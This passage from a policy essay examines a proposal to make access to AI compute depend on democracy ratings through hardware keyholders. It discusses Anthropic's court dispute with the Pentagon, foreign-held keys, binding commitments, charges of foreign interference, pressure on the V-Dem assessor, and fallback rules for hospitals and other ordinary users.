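The decision may not stand. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three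 major cases since 2018. The full court does not seem to have decided yet whether to rehear the case.

A published rule would appeal to a company in this position because the company could say that it applies the same term to every customer and is not taking sides. But the two courts' reasoning suggests that this would be only a partial defence. Anthropic won in California because the government had retaliated against its speech, and lost in Washington because the majority saw a dispute over a contract term. The more automatic a refusal is, the more it looks like a contract term. A rule would better address the department's practical worry, since a refusal that takes effect months after a score comes out would not surprise soldiers during an operation.

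The punishment also had limits, because the department stopped buying from Anthropic but did not force it to supply anything. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, and it raised 81.3 billion dollars in its stock market debut on 19 November. A company of that size can afford to refuse, but a university or a small audit firm with a key might not be able to. The government may have harsher tools, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Punishment also works better when a rival will sell without the condition, so one keyholder's rule has little effect unless the others adopt it too.

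### Keyholders under the government they judge

Viktor Orbán had no power over the governments that voted to suspend Hungary's EU money, except through his vetoes, and Liberia has no power over the MCC. Whether compute keyholders would be as independent of the government they were judging depends on the country. Hungary imports its AI chips and relies on American models, so its keyholders would mostly be foreign. The companies that design the leading chips and run the largest clouds are American, so the keyholders for the United States would mostly be under American law. A democracy trigger would therefore have the most effect on countries that depend on others for compute and the least where the most powerful AI systems are, including the United States, which has just had one of V-Dem's steepest falls.

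The best reply is to put some of the keys abroad. A government can seize a data centre, but with a lock like Petrie's the chips would stop within days unless the foreign keyholders kept signing. It is uncertain whether the lock would survive tampering by the government. Petrie's main concern is a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars. He treats a state that openly takes its chips apart as a more ambitious threat, since the state may have helped design and make them.

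A government would also have to let foreigners hold a veto over its data centres. No American administration is likely to accept that for military computing, and China's government would not either. States might agree if each held keys to the others' chips as part of a wider agreement about AI risks. They would need to be fairly confident that nobody would use the keys for ordinary bargaining, and Orbán's trading of vetoes for EU money gives them reason to doubt that.

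Petrie and colleagues describe a milder arrangement called a binding commitment, in which a chip's owner accepts a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel them early, and others can check that the commitment is in place. A government that respects its courts today could bind its own data centres for, say, two years at a time. If the parties also agreed to renew well before the deadline, a party that planned to back out would give the others some warning. A government's failure to renew would be public and dated, and might be an earlier signal than anything in V-Dem's data. But a new government that wanted to escape the rules would only have to wait for the period to end, and a longer period would also bind honest successors.

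### The charge of interference

Using a foreign score to decide who may use AI compute will look to many people like foreign control. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Jai Vipra, a researcher at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, presents the controls themselves as the danger. She starts from the extraordinary concentration of the chip market. A democracy rule would also let a European research project decide which countries qualify, using a scale on which most rich Western countries do well.

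Authoritarian governments have long used such complaints for their own purposes. Just Security, an online law journal, reports that China's government announced a policy of cyber sovereignty in 2010 and that Vladimir Putin followed. It warns that pursuing national AI could cut whole countries off further from the global internet. A government can more easily win support for a closed national system if it can say that foreigners are about to switch off the country's computers.

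A dispute in India shows how the conflict might go. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft cut off its email and other services within days. No Indian authority had found any wrongdoing by Nayara. The company sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. A keyholder that does business in the target country has staff and property there, and a local judge can order it to sign.

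One answer is to get the government's consent beforehand, in the contract for the chips or in a treaty. A government that accepted the rule when it bought the chips would have weaker grounds to complain later, just as Hungary's complaint was weaker because it had joined the EU. It also helps if the rule applies to every country, including strong democracies such as Sweden, and uses assessors from several regions. A government that has taken over its own courts would still complain, because it has more reason than most to blame a foreign enemy. But the complaint would persuade fewer of the people who matter, such as other governments deciding whether to retaliate.

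### Pressure on the assessor

Governments already attack V-Dem, even though all it can do is embarrass them. If access to AI compute depended on its score, the attacks would get worse, and its small institute would be an easy target. Hackers would have a reason to steal its signing key. Petrie's precautions for licence keys would help, since several people would have to cooperate to use the key and copies would be kept in different places.

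Tying compute to the score could also change the ratings. V-Dem's experts often rate their own country, and many work at universities that need computing. They would have a reason to rate the country higher if they thought a low mark might shut down their department's research, or lower if they wanted outsiders to act against the president. V-Dem's model could not easily correct for a whole group of experts changing how they rate once the score had consequences.

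Relying on several indices would make any one assessor less worth attacking. A milder consequence, such as a 60-day wait, would also give people less reason to hack V-Dem. V-Dem might not want to serve as an assessor. A keyholder could use its public data without its agreement, but then V-Dem would not have promised to publish on time or to settle disputes about revisions.

### Ordinary users

When the EU suspended Hungary's funds, the Hungarian government still had to pay people who already had grants. A company that lost its cloud service would have no similar protection. If keyholders refused a whole country, its hospitals, schools and opposition newspapers would lose service along with the interior ministry, which could probably find another supplier sooner than they could.

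Petrie and colleagues propose a partial remedy called a baseline ruleset. When a licence lapses, a chip would fall back to a limited set of safe uses instead of stopping completely. These might include working in small clusters, and the designers could make some uses impossible to switch off. A hospital could then keep using AI to read scans even though nobody in the country could train a large new model.

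The ministry could also use the baseline to run a small model that sorts through its opponents' messages, and the chip could not easily distinguish that job from a hospital's. Raising or lowering the limit would affect both jobs. Sastry and colleagues point out that reaching a given level of AI performance takes less compute each year. A baseline generous enough for a hospital in 2026 would therefore let a police force do considerably more with the same chips in 2030, unless the keyholders kept lowering it.
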